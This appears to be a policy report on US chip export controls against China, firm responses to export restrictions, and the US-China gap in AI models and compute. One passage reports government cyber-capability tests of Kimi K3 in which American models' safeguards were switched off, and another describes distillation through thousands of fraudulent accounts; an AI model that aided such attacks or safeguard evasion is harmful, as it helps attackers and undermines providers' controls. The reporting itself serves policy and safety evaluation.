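China's dependence on American chips is also useful to Washington only if cutting off access would hurt China. An operator in Johor can switch off a rented chip, but nobody can switch off one already in Shanghai, so renting seems to suit the dependence strategy better than selling. Yet American policy now makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad while offering them a way to import H200s. The November limit applies to rented H200s as well, which weakens the best defence of this combination, that data centres abroad also rent out Blackwells, which are newer than H200s.

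ChinaTalk estimates that each additional 10 percent of China's rented compute that BIS blocks under the rule would delay the growth of China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

### Security, commercial and bargaining motives

Much of the policy fits a security motive. The rules single out companies from countries under an arms embargo and cost American suppliers sales. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to install 1.12 million H200 chips in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, which would have roughly doubled China's overseas compute. BIS returned the applications without approving them.

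Other decisions are hard to explain by security alone. One is the condition that H200 sales must not reduce supplies for American customers. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Washington also raised tariffs at the same time on chips with the same performance. Taiwan makes most of these chips, and an American laboratory must test them before export, so they have to enter the United States first. The tariff could therefore work like an export tax, which the US Constitution forbids Congress to impose directly. In Alekseev and Lin's model, taxing dual-use exports is better than banning them, but an ideal tax would reflect the military risk of each sale, and nothing suggests that officials calculated this tariff that way.

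The November rule's exemption for American companies in the five countries has both a commercial and a security explanation, since it gives them an advantage over local rivals and Washington can supervise them more easily. The rule also omits data centres in the United States, which makes little sense for security because a Chinese company can train the same model in Virginia as in Johor. The omission may reflect the limits of export law, and ChinaTalk expects BIS to address it.

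The UAE's terms look more like a bargain. When BIS relaxed controls on the country in July 2026, it cited the UAE's support for American military operations and its promises to invest in American AI infrastructure, as well as its commitment to prevent diversion. Singapore and Malaysia got no similar terms in November.

Bargaining best explains what happened to the Affiliates Rule, the extension of the Entity List that Washington postponed as part of the Busan truce. When BIS issued the rule in September 2025, Kessler said it would close loopholes that undermined national security. BIS suspended it six weeks later (Blank Rome, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, 2025) and has since extended the suspension (PolicyRisk, *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*, 2026). The security argument for the rule had not changed in those six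 weeks, but China had shown that it could retaliate.

The timing of the November rule is more ambiguous. BIS released it four days after Huang's resignation and three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, while Congress was demanding action. BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write. The rule's unusual origin and Bessent's complaints about Megaspeed suggest that the scandal helped other departments overcome resistance at Commerce.

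The rule took effect on the day of the summit. Washington would probably have offered to delay it if it had been meant only as a threat for the meeting. The rule still leaves plenty of room for bargaining, because BIS will judge applications from data centres case by case and has published no criteria. China's suspension of its wider rare-earth controls ends on 10 January, five weeks before existing data centres need their licences, so American negotiators could offer to approve some licences in return for minerals.

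## How firms respond to political risk and export controls

Export controls work through the companies that have to obey them. A company that loses a customer or supplier because of politics, or expects to, can stop selling, change suppliers, invent a substitute or lobby for an exemption. The mix of these responses determines how much technology still reaches a rival country and who pays for the restrictions. Most of the evidence concerns the Entity List, a 2007 rule on military uses and the American tariffs of 2018, rather than the recent rules on AI chips.

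### Stopping sales

*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024; revised February 2025) studies American companies with Chinese customers that BIS had put on the Entity List or on one of two smaller lists, one for military users and one for buyers it could not verify. It compares these suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China but had no listed customers.

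The suppliers stopped selling to the listed customers, as BIS intended. They also ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and began 60 to 68 percent fewer relationships in China. An American exporter can be liable if its customer resells the goods to a listed company, so refusing a legal sale can be more profitable than making it. Suppose a sale would earn $1 million but carries a 1 percent chance that the goods reach a listed company and cost the supplier $200 million in fines and lost export rights. The expected loss is $2 million, twice the profit.

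Few suppliers replaced the lost business elsewhere. Over the next three years, the suppliers had no more American customers than before, and the shares of their customers in the European Union and in friendly Asian countries did not rise. Their revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their workforce by 6.6 percent relative to similar companies, but their investment did not fall significantly. Chinese companies had made up only 9.4 percent of their customers on average, so the ones they lost were probably large buyers.

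Investors reacted as soon as BIS announced a listing. Within 20 days, the supplier's shares had lost about 2.5 percent relative to what general market movements would predict, an average of $857 million per supplier and about $130 billion across the 156 suppliers in the sample. This total is what investors expected the listings to cost over many years, not a measure of sales already lost, and it may include their fear of further controls or Chinese retaliation.

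Two features of the data may exaggerate the damage. First, for the estimates of revenue and jobs, Crosignani and colleagues left out 17 cases in which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's shares most, which tilts the sample towards suppliers that suffered. They report similar but noisier results with those cases included. Second, the records of who sells to whom come from company filings, press releases and news reports. A supplier has good reason to stop publicising its Chinese customers once one of them is blacklisted, so some relationships that seem to have ended may have continued unreported.

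American customs records don't have that second problem, and they show a similar pattern. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, examines the controls the United States placed on exports to Russia in 2014. Affected companies became less likely to sell the targeted goods to Russia. They also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. The share of American exports under control doubled between 2010 and 2024, so more companies now face these costs.

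### Changing suppliers

Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies that lost American suppliers formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers and soon had about as many suppliers as before. Their existing suppliers outside the United States also earned more revenue, especially those in US-allied countries. For example, Chinese chipmakers bought more equipment from ASML until the Dutch government restricted those sales too.

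CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to one of Crosignani's co-authors, accepts that controls reduce American companies' sales but argues that the losses should be judged by those companies' position relative to foreign competitors. That is a fair standard for a security policy, but a control without allied support does especially badly by it. When an ally's company takes over the sale, the American company loses ground to a competitor and the Chinese buyer still gets its machine.

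A firm that replaces all its lost suppliers may still end up with worse ones. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, compared 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar unlisted ones. They estimate that listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, total assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent. The revenue loss grew from 35 percent after one year to 82 percent after five, though the five-year figure depends on companies listed before 2020. The companies' solvency did not change significantly, so they seem to have shrunk without going bankrupt.

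Declines this large are hard to explain if replacement was easy, but there are reasons for caution. The sample includes only the 149 companies, out of 1,227 Chinese entries on the list, that had enough financial data and reported for at least three years after listing, so it leaves out any company that collapsed quickly. On the other hand, a listed company can move its business to a new company with a different name, which Albertson and colleagues could not track. The old company would then appear to lose revenue that its owners still earn. Customers may also have avoided listed companies because they seemed risky, whatever the quality of their products.

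American companies that buy from China have moved more cautiously. Yang, Song and colleagues, in *Navigating geopolitical risks*, studied listed American companies from 2009 to 2022. After 2017, when the first Trump administration hardened policy towards China, companies in industries important to national security had 29 percent fewer Chinese suppliers relative to companies in other industries. Both groups kept adding Chinese suppliers throughout the period, but political pressure slowed the growth in strategic industries. The gap was smaller among companies that depended more on China as a market or a source of supplies.

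Buyers' alternatives also mattered. *Allied import options available* (2025), a study in *The Review of International Organizations*, found that American imports from China fell much more for products that the United States already bought from many countries. Only suppliers in allied and friendly countries had this effect. An importer that leaves China for another unfriendly country may have to move again, so it makes sense to give such a supplier less weight, even if its prices are good.

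### Inventing substitutes after the 2007 rule

A company with no good replacement supplier can try to invent a substitute. The best-known evidence comes from a rule that BIS issued in June 2007. It required a licence to export certain otherwise unrestricted products to China if the exporter knew or should have known that they were meant for military use. A 2006 draft covered 77 categories of goods, but BIS dropped 18 after public comments and a review, leaving 59.

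Liu and colleagues compared two groups of Chinese companies in their study of export controls and innovation in sanctioned countries. One group had imported at least one of the 59 controlled products before 2007, while the other had imported dropped products but no controlled ones. If the rule changed what companies did, the two groups should have diverged after 2007.

| Outcome at affected companies | Change relative to the comparison group |
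|---|---|
| Imports of controlled products from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled products from all countries | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled products | +65.1% |
| Inventors named on applications | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |

Chinese imports from the United States fell steeply even though the rule formally covered only military uses. American exporters, especially smaller ones, struggled to work out which Chinese companies had ties to the armed forces, and many avoided the risk altogether. Chinese purchases from other countries did not rise to make up for the loss.

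The import figures probably overstate the rule's effect. By definition, the comparison companies had bought no controlled products before 2007, so only the affected companies had such purchases to cut, and companies often stop buying a product for reasons unrelated to the rule. A simpler measure that avoids this problem, the controlled products' share of all Chinese imports from the United States, also declined after 2007, but not to zero.

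Before 2007, only about 12 percent of the companies applied for a patent in a typical year, and the 41.3 percent increase in applications amounts to roughly one extra application a year for every ten companies. The R&D figure depends on the unit of measurement. About two-thirds of the companies reported no R&D spending, and the function Liu and colleagues used to keep them in the calculation gives a different percentage if spending is measured in yuan than if it is measured in thousands of yuan. A safer conclusion is that affected companies became 3.6 percentage points more likely to do any R&D, from a starting point of 32 percent.

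BIS considered military usefulness, the volume of American exports and whether other countries sold the products when choosing which ones to drop, so the two groups of importers may have differed from the start. When Liu and colleagues matched companies on their earlier sales, growth, R&D and patents, patenting still rose, but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. Another method required complete records for every company and so used a much smaller sample. Its most consistent result was the rise in patents related to the controlled products. The evidence that patenting rose is therefore stronger than the evidence that R&D spending did.

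Chinese suppliers of the controlled products responded even more strongly. Their related patent applications rose by 361 percent, though only from about 0.02 to 0.09 per company each year. Liu and colleagues identified these suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, the earliest available. Companies that had developed a good substitute after 2007 were more likely to be suppliers by then, so the sample may overrepresent successful companies.

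Studies of the Entity List generally reach similar conclusions. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a preliminary paper by Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), found that R&D and patenting rose at companies on the list, at other companies that imported the same products, and at upstream suppliers. When BIS added a company to the list, the shares of its Chinese suppliers rose and those of its American suppliers fell, so investors apparently expected the Chinese suppliers to take over the business.

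### Patents and production

More patents don't necessarily mean that Chinese companies recovered what they had lost. A company can patent an invention without being able to make it in volume, or at a price and quality that customers will accept.

The extra patents seem to reflect real inventions. Since 2008 Chinese law has barred patents on technology already known anywhere in the world, and the number of approved applications rose too. But a new design can still be worse than the imported part it replaces. Only about a fifth of the affected companies' additional applications concerned the controlled technologies. The rest were in other fields, which suggests that many companies were redesigning products or moving into different ones rather than simply copying the missing part.

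Sales and capital fell, which suggests that the substitutes were not as good as the imports. The fall was slight, so most companies evidently found some way to carry on. R&D spending also partly reflects what the control cost them, because money spent reinventing a component they used to buy can't be spent on anything else. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra innovation led to lasting technological upgrading or large productivity gains.

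Other work suggests that a control's effect depends on where in the supply chain it falls. Liu, Ruan and Zheng cite research by Han, Jiang and Mei, who found that sanctions on the technologies a Chinese industry builds on reduced its innovation, productivity and profits, while sanctions on the industries that build on its technology had the opposite effect. Albertson and colleagues' results also show that innovation and decline can happen together. The value of listed companies' intangible assets, which include patents, fell sharply and then partly recovered in the fourth and fifth years. Albertson and colleagues think new patents may explain the recovery. But in the fifth year the same companies employed 64 percent fewer people than they would have without the listing.

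The 2007 rule and the Entity List prompted a search for substitutes, but there is much less evidence that the search succeeded. Data on the substitutes' output, defect rates, prices and exports would be better evidence.

### Innovation before supplies stop

Companies may also invent substitutes because they fear a future cut-off in supply. Flynn and colleagues tested this with American patents, using their measure of each industry's exposure to political risk in the countries it imports from. A rise of one standard deviation in exposure increased an industry's patenting by about 22 percent. Among minerals, where the location of deposits determines the exposure, the increase was about 27 percent. The effects were larger over decades than from year to year, since research takes time.

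Suppose a company imports a million components a year at $100 each and could make them itself for $150. A $6 million research project would lower its own cost to $120. The project is worthless while imports continue, because $100 is still cheaper, but it saves $30 million if supplies stop for a year. It is worth paying for once the chance of such a stoppage exceeds 20 percent. If the research unexpectedly cut the cost to $90, the company would stop importing even if the danger passed.

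This logic also suggests that companies between the most and least productive should respond most, because the most productive already make their own inputs and the least productive would lose money doing so even in a crisis. Flynn and colleagues found the largest effect at companies between the 75th and 90th percentiles of earlier patenting, a smaller one at the very top and almost none in the bottom quarter. Private companies accounted for nearly all of the increase. It also appeared in industries that the US government does not classify as critical, so government programmes can't be the main explanation.

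The link between exposure and patenting disappears when exposure is measured with exports instead of imports. This placebo test suggests that the concern is about supplies. In the yearly data, the coefficient drops from 0.34 with imports to −0.05 with exports. The same test on data by decade provides much weaker evidence, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect.

In data from many countries, political risk in non-allied supplier countries led to more patenting, while risk in allied ones had no clear effect. Most of the difference came from changes in how a supplier country was governed, such as military involvement in politics or weaker democratic accountability. Wars and ethnic tension produced no such difference. Companies seem to have been protecting themselves against the chance that an unaccountable government would cut off its rivals while still supplying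 its allies, whereas a war can stop a mine from shipping to anyone.

American patenting rose when an industry's exposure to political risk increased, but there was little sign that it fell when the risk subsided, as one would expect if companies keep what they have learned. Trade figures suggest that the new technology also replaced some imports. When political risk rose in a country, its exports fell more in industries that had sold mainly to highly innovative markets, where companies could best develop alternatives. The trade figures are more direct evidence of recovered capability than patent counts are.

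Most countries can't respond to foreign risk by innovating more. Flynn and colleagues found a detectable increase in innovation only where an industry was already in the top quarter for patenting.

### Leaving, staying or asking for an exemption

A company can also try to change the rule or its own treatment under it. Companies usually apply for export licences in confidence, so there is better evidence on lobbying from the tariffs that the United States imposed on Chinese goods from 2018. These had raised the average duty on the affected goods by around 20 percentage points by the end of 2019, and American importers could ask the government to exempt particular products. *Exclusions for Sale* (Paris School of Economics, 2024) counts 52,746 requests from 4,771 companies and other organisations, about 11 each.

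Many exemption requests came from companies that the tariffs nominally protected. *Protection forestall* (2022) found that large multinationals that imported heavily from China sought exemptions from tariffs on their own industry's products. A tariff on finished goods helps a company that makes them in Ohio but hurts a competitor that makes them in Guangdong and ships them home.

*Allied import options available* finds that requests were much more common for products that lacked other sources. As with the fall in imports, only sources in allied and friendly countries made a difference. Importers tended to switch to a supplier in one of these countries if there was one, and to lobby otherwise.

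Most American multinationals with subsidiaries in China neither left the country nor publicly opposed the tariffs. *In the Middle*, by Liu, Zhang and Vortherms, reports that the tariffs hurt over 63 percent of these companies, yet only 22 percent voiced opposition and 7 percent left. Wilson Center's *Unstoppable Force Meets an Immovable Object* reports that 65 percent did neither and instead adjusted how they did business. Owners of older and larger subsidiaries had more to lose by leaving, because they could not recover what they had already invested.

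Political risk from the US-China trade war led more foreign companies to leave China. Vortherms and Zhang (2024), in *Political risk and firm exit*, used records of all foreign-invested companies registered in China between 2017 and 2019. The University of Kansas' *Political risks from US-China trade war lead to increased firm exits* puts the resulting rise in exits at 34 percent. Most companies could still have stayed. If 6 in 100 would have left anyway, a 34 percent increase would raise that to about 8.

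### How far firms still follow cost

If the expected loss from political disruption, $G$, counts as a cost, the claim that companies base their decisions on cost risks becoming true by definition, because a large enough $G$ could explain any decision. A real test is whether companies respond less to politics when responding costs them more.

Firms generally weigh political risk against their commercial interests. Companies that depended on China cut back less on Chinese suppliers, those with large investments there were more likely to stay, and importers moved away from China mainly when they had a suitable alternative. Even refusing to sell to Chinese customers that are not on export control lists can make commercial sense, because the penalty for a mistake can far exceed the profit on a sale. Most of this behaviour suggests that political risk changes close decisions. It gives little support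 to the idea that politics overrides strong commercial interests, since American companies in strategic industries were still adding Chinese suppliers years after Washington turned against the practice.

One result fits less well. Yang and colleagues found that during the first Trump administration, the gap in Chinese suppliers existed only among companies that leaned Republican. The gap appeared among other companies after President Biden took office and kept up the pressure. The Republican-leaning companies may have had more to lose by displeasing their own party's government, or their managers may have agreed with it.

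Cost has much less influence on a technology transfer once a government forbids the sale outright. The supplier can't legally sell at any price, and the buyer must choose between inferior suppliers, its own research and smuggling. Profit still helps determine which of these it chooses.

### Whether the results carry over to AI chips

Albertson and colleagues point out that their results don't cover controls on types of goods, such as AI chips. The Entity List names particular buyers, so an unlisted Chinese company can still obtain many of the products that a listed one can't. A control on chips leaves far fewer legal buyers in China and makes it harder for a listed company to move its business to a new company.

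Suppliers will probably refuse some legal sales under the November 2026 rule as well. A mistake about who uses a foreign data centre could be very expensive, so some suppliers will find it easier to turn away any data centre with Chinese tenants, including those that stay below the limit.

The findings of Crosignani and colleagues about American suppliers' losses apply less well during the AI boom. Those suppliers could not replace their Chinese customers, whereas Nvidia's sales outside China have grown quickly. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries since 2017, and found no substantial evidence so far that the controls had harmed their innovation. That could change if demand for AI chips fell and companies needed the Chinese sales they had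 lost.

Chinese companies have at least as strong an incentive to invent substitutes for AI chips as they had for the products controlled under the 2007 rule, but the task is harder. Those earlier products had not needed a licence for China before 2007, and BIS had considered foreign availability when choosing them. Leading AI chips depend on lithography machines that only ASML makes and that it cannot sell to China. A Chinese designer can patent an excellent chip but have no factory able to make it in quantity, so patent counts are an even poorer guide here than they were for the products of 2007. The number and performance of working chips that Chinese factories produce would be much better measures.

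Patenting at the companies that the 2007 rule affected kept growing over the following six years. If a substitute for an AI chip took that long to arrive, the American maker would already have replaced the original several times. But China has a far larger research base than in 2007, so many of its industries are among those that Flynn and colleagues would expect to respond. If their finding that innovation outlasts the risk also holds in China, licensing H200 sales now will not undo the investments that Chinese chipmakers have made since 2022.

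## How AI capabilities spread under restriction

When AI spreads to a country, that country may gain the ability to train a frontier model, to run one for many users, or only to use one. Chip controls affect these abilities very differently.

| Ability | What it takes | Effect of chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Tens of thousands of advanced chips, skilled researchers and good data | Large, unless the developer gets chips by another route |
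| Running it for many users | More chips as the number of users grows | Large |
| Using it | An internet connection, or a copy of the weights and enough chips to run it | Small |

Serving a model to the public takes far more chips than running a private copy. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, is an example. Woodward and Rogoyski give its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, so holding it in memory requires at least 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A university or a medium-sized company can afford that. But Moonshot, which serves the public, neared its server limit and had to pause new subscriptions while it added capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

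Pretraining builds a model's basic abilities, and post-training refines how it performs particular tasks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects the new limits on rented chips to hit mainly the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute rose from about 5 percent in early 2024 to a projected 55 percent by late 2026. If Chinese developers follow this trend, a shortage of chips would slow their post-training too.

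### The gap between American and Chinese models

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of capabilities. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that has ranged from 4 to 14 months. US government testers get similar results. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. In April, the US government estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind, though Inc. Russia notes that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a small American model on five of seven tests.

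The gap looks much smaller as a difference in scores. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were 3 percent behind in October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. That 2.3-point gap could still mean a lag of almost six months if the best American score rises by 0.4 points a month.

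*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, points out that measuring the gap in months also has a problem, because developers release models at intervals. Suppose a Chinese model scores 60 in July, and American models scored 58 the previous December and 62 in March. China is seven months behind if we compare its model with the weaker American model, and four months behind if we compare it with the stronger.

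The most recent rankings suggest that the gap has widened again. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. By late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis released a new version of its index in October, so different tests may explain part of the increase from 3 points to 18. Epoch estimated the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, and Ahmed reports that it could grow to nine.

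The size of the gap also depends on the task. A week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI published a joint test of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32 percent on a benchmark of 41 software flaws, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such tasks. But K3 never achieved the most serious outcome on that benchmark, while the leading American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

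These results are preliminary, and the simulated network had no active defenders. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so the practical difference for an attacker may be smaller than the difference in scores. Moonshot later released K3's weights, according to TechInformed, while Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk.

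Open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months across all kinds of task since January 2026. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports a UK government finding that the gap in cyber ability narrowed during the year.

### The gap in compute

China is much further behind in compute than in models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated earlier in 2026 that Chinese companies have access to the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, including chips rented abroad, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14 percent of the leading chip designers' total output, which Epoch calculates at 20 million. A companion ChinaTalk article reached nearly the same figure for China by estimating how much computing Chinese AI services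 need, though its author says this involved a good deal of guesswork.

Epoch AI estimates that five American cloud companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute. Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, slightly more than the high end of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China.

Smuggled chips may provide a large part of China's compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Evidence from indictments and news investigations accounts for nearly 300,000, and the rest is Epoch's allowance for undetected smuggling.

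Huawei makes fewer chips than that in a year. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute cites an estimate that its 2026 output will equal 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for American producers. In total processing performance (TPP), Huawei's output would equal roughly 210,000 to 550,000 H100s.

### Open models and American policy

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, and American controls may have encouraged programmers in China to build on open models. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs of this on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted forks, the copies programmers make of shared code to develop it further, around four American policy events: a 2022 law subsidising American chipmaking, the chip controls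 of October 2022, and the tighter rules of October 2023 and December 2024.

Around these events, weekly forks per language-model repository rose by 0.143 in the series linked to China and by 0.012 in the series linked to the United States.

This association does not prove that American policy caused the difference. Jin and colleagues did not know where the programmers were, so they counted every fork up to hour 17 of the day as Chinese and every later one as American. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, so unless Jin and colleagues converted the hours, their Chinese series includes the European working day and part of the American morning. It also covers 18 of the 24 hours, so a worldwide rise spread evenly over the day would look three times as large in it as in the American series. That is far less than the twelvefold difference they found, but nobody can tell from these data how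 much of the rise came from China.

Programmers may also have been reacting to DeepSeek's V3 model, released on 26 December 2024, 24 days after the December rules and within the five weeks that Jin and colleagues examined. Their comparison of language-model repositories with other software rules out a general rise in programming activity but not a surge of interest in a new model. With only four events, one such coincidence can matter a lot. Records of programmers' actual locations would make the test much stronger, as would policy events in weeks when nobody released an important model.

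Jin and colleagues found that Chinese open-weight models have spread widely in research. American and Chinese scientists mention them in papers at similar rates, and researchers at American companies use them too. But American patents hardly ever mention a Chinese model, though they often mention Llama, ChatGPT or Claude. Jin and colleagues suspect that legal reviews and political caution keep companies from naming Chinese models. If so, the patents understate how much American business uses them. Publication delays may also contribute to the gap, because the US patent office usually publishes applications 18 months after filing, and the best-known DeepSeek models date from 2025.

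Singh reports that American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models since Kimi K3 came out but had not done so by mid-November 2026. The models are popular with small and medium-sized American businesses because they are cheap. An employee of a Chinese laboratory suggested that lawmakers could make it illegal to download and use the models, since removing every copy from the internet would be difficult. Nvidia, which benefits when American companies need chips to run Chinese models, has lobbied against such restrictions. A ban would take some American users away from Chinese developers, but it would not reduce their ability to train models.

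### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer obtain some of a stronger model's abilities without paying for all the compute behind them. A Chinese team can put a difficult question to an American model once and then train its own models on the answer repeatedly. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 bilingual training examples for an Alibaba model. The case comes from a November 2026 Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which NDTV carried as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. Reuters also stresses that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

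In September 2026 three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) reports. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop.

Anthropic has published the largest figures on suspected distillation. In February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security. By September it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the resulting models improved.

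China's embassy in Washington dismissed a similar White House accusation in April as "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. Distillation is indeed common and isn't itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

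Sources disagree about how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot says Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation.

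American companies' attempts to block distillation partly test how much it has helped Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports, citing people familiar with the companies, that better safeguards slowed Moonshot and helped delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, which had been planned for November. Moonshot has reportedly begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. If these accounts are right, distillation has helped both companies considerably, but they don't establish that it was the main cause of the catch-up. Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month, and says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size.

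### Rival explanations of China's progress

Besides distillation, the usual explanations are that scarcity forced Chinese developers to become efficient, that they got foreign chips anyway, that China has excellent researchers, and that it now makes its own chips. These can all be true at once, and their effects multiply:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{progress per chip}$$

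Suppose the leaders' effective compute grows tenfold a year. They then have $10^{7/12}$, or about 3.8, times as much as a developer seven months behind. If that developer has only a tenth as many chips, it must be getting about 2.6 times as much effective compute from each one. Efficient methods, distilled data or talented researchers could each account for this difference, so we can't tell from the size of the gap which of them did.

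| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Efficiency under scarcity | Training records that show less computation for the same result, without the use of American models' answers |
| Foreign chips | Companies that lose access to rented chips fall behind those that train in China |
| Distillation | Progress slows at the companies that relied on it most when American developers block it |
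| Talent | Companies with better researchers pull ahead of others with similar chips and data |
| Home-made chips | A leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips |

Using foreign chips is the way AI capabilities spread under restriction that has the best evidence so far. Moonshot trains on rented chips, mostly abroad, and reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all of its overseas compute. A person who knows its operations said capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. Alibaba and ByteDance have also trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025).

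Chinese-made chips can't yet account for much of China's progress in training AI models. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, said that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training, and that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Chan considers the performance of models trained entirely on Chinese chips "the real benchmark".

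The case for efficiency is stronger, but the evidence for it overlaps with the evidence for distillation. Chan told Congress in April that Chinese companies concentrated on efficiency partly because they lacked compute and capital. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research on saving compute grew relative to American research after the 2022 controls. But they compared the number of contributions, and Chinese AI research was growing quickly overall, so the share devoted to saving compute may have changed much less. A model can also look cheap to train because it learned partly from the outputs of models that American companies paid to train. To settle this, developers would have to disclose how much compute they used and where their training data came from, which few have reason to do.

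People often overstate how much talent explains China's position in AI. Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. She adds that chip shortages make it harder for Chinese laboratories to recruit, because researchers there are less free to test new ideas. Her figures cover only people who had already moved to the United States, not researchers who trained in China and stayed, as many at DeepSeek did. A large pool of researchers also changes slowly, so it can help explain why China is a close second but not why the gap narrowed or widened within a few months.

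Poor results on unfamiliar tests are weaker evidence of distillation than they seem. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor showing on hacking tasks, presumably because a model trained on another's answers handles familiar problems better than new ones. But Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that companies across the industry buy training data aimed at the benchmarks on which they are behind, which would produce the same pattern without any distillation.

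A better test begins on 17 February 2027, when existing data centres abroad will need licences to keep renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind Z.ai and DeepSeek after that date, foreign chips mattered a great deal. If all four slow down together, the safeguards against distillation are a likelier cause. Even this comparison will be imperfect, because BIS may still license some of the renting and American companies may tighten their safeguards against some developers more than others.

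### Progress without controls

China's average lag is seven months, so controls can have set it back by roughly that much at most, unless it would otherwise have taken the lead. Epoch's figures begin in 2023, after the first chip controls, so they don't show how large the gap was before them.

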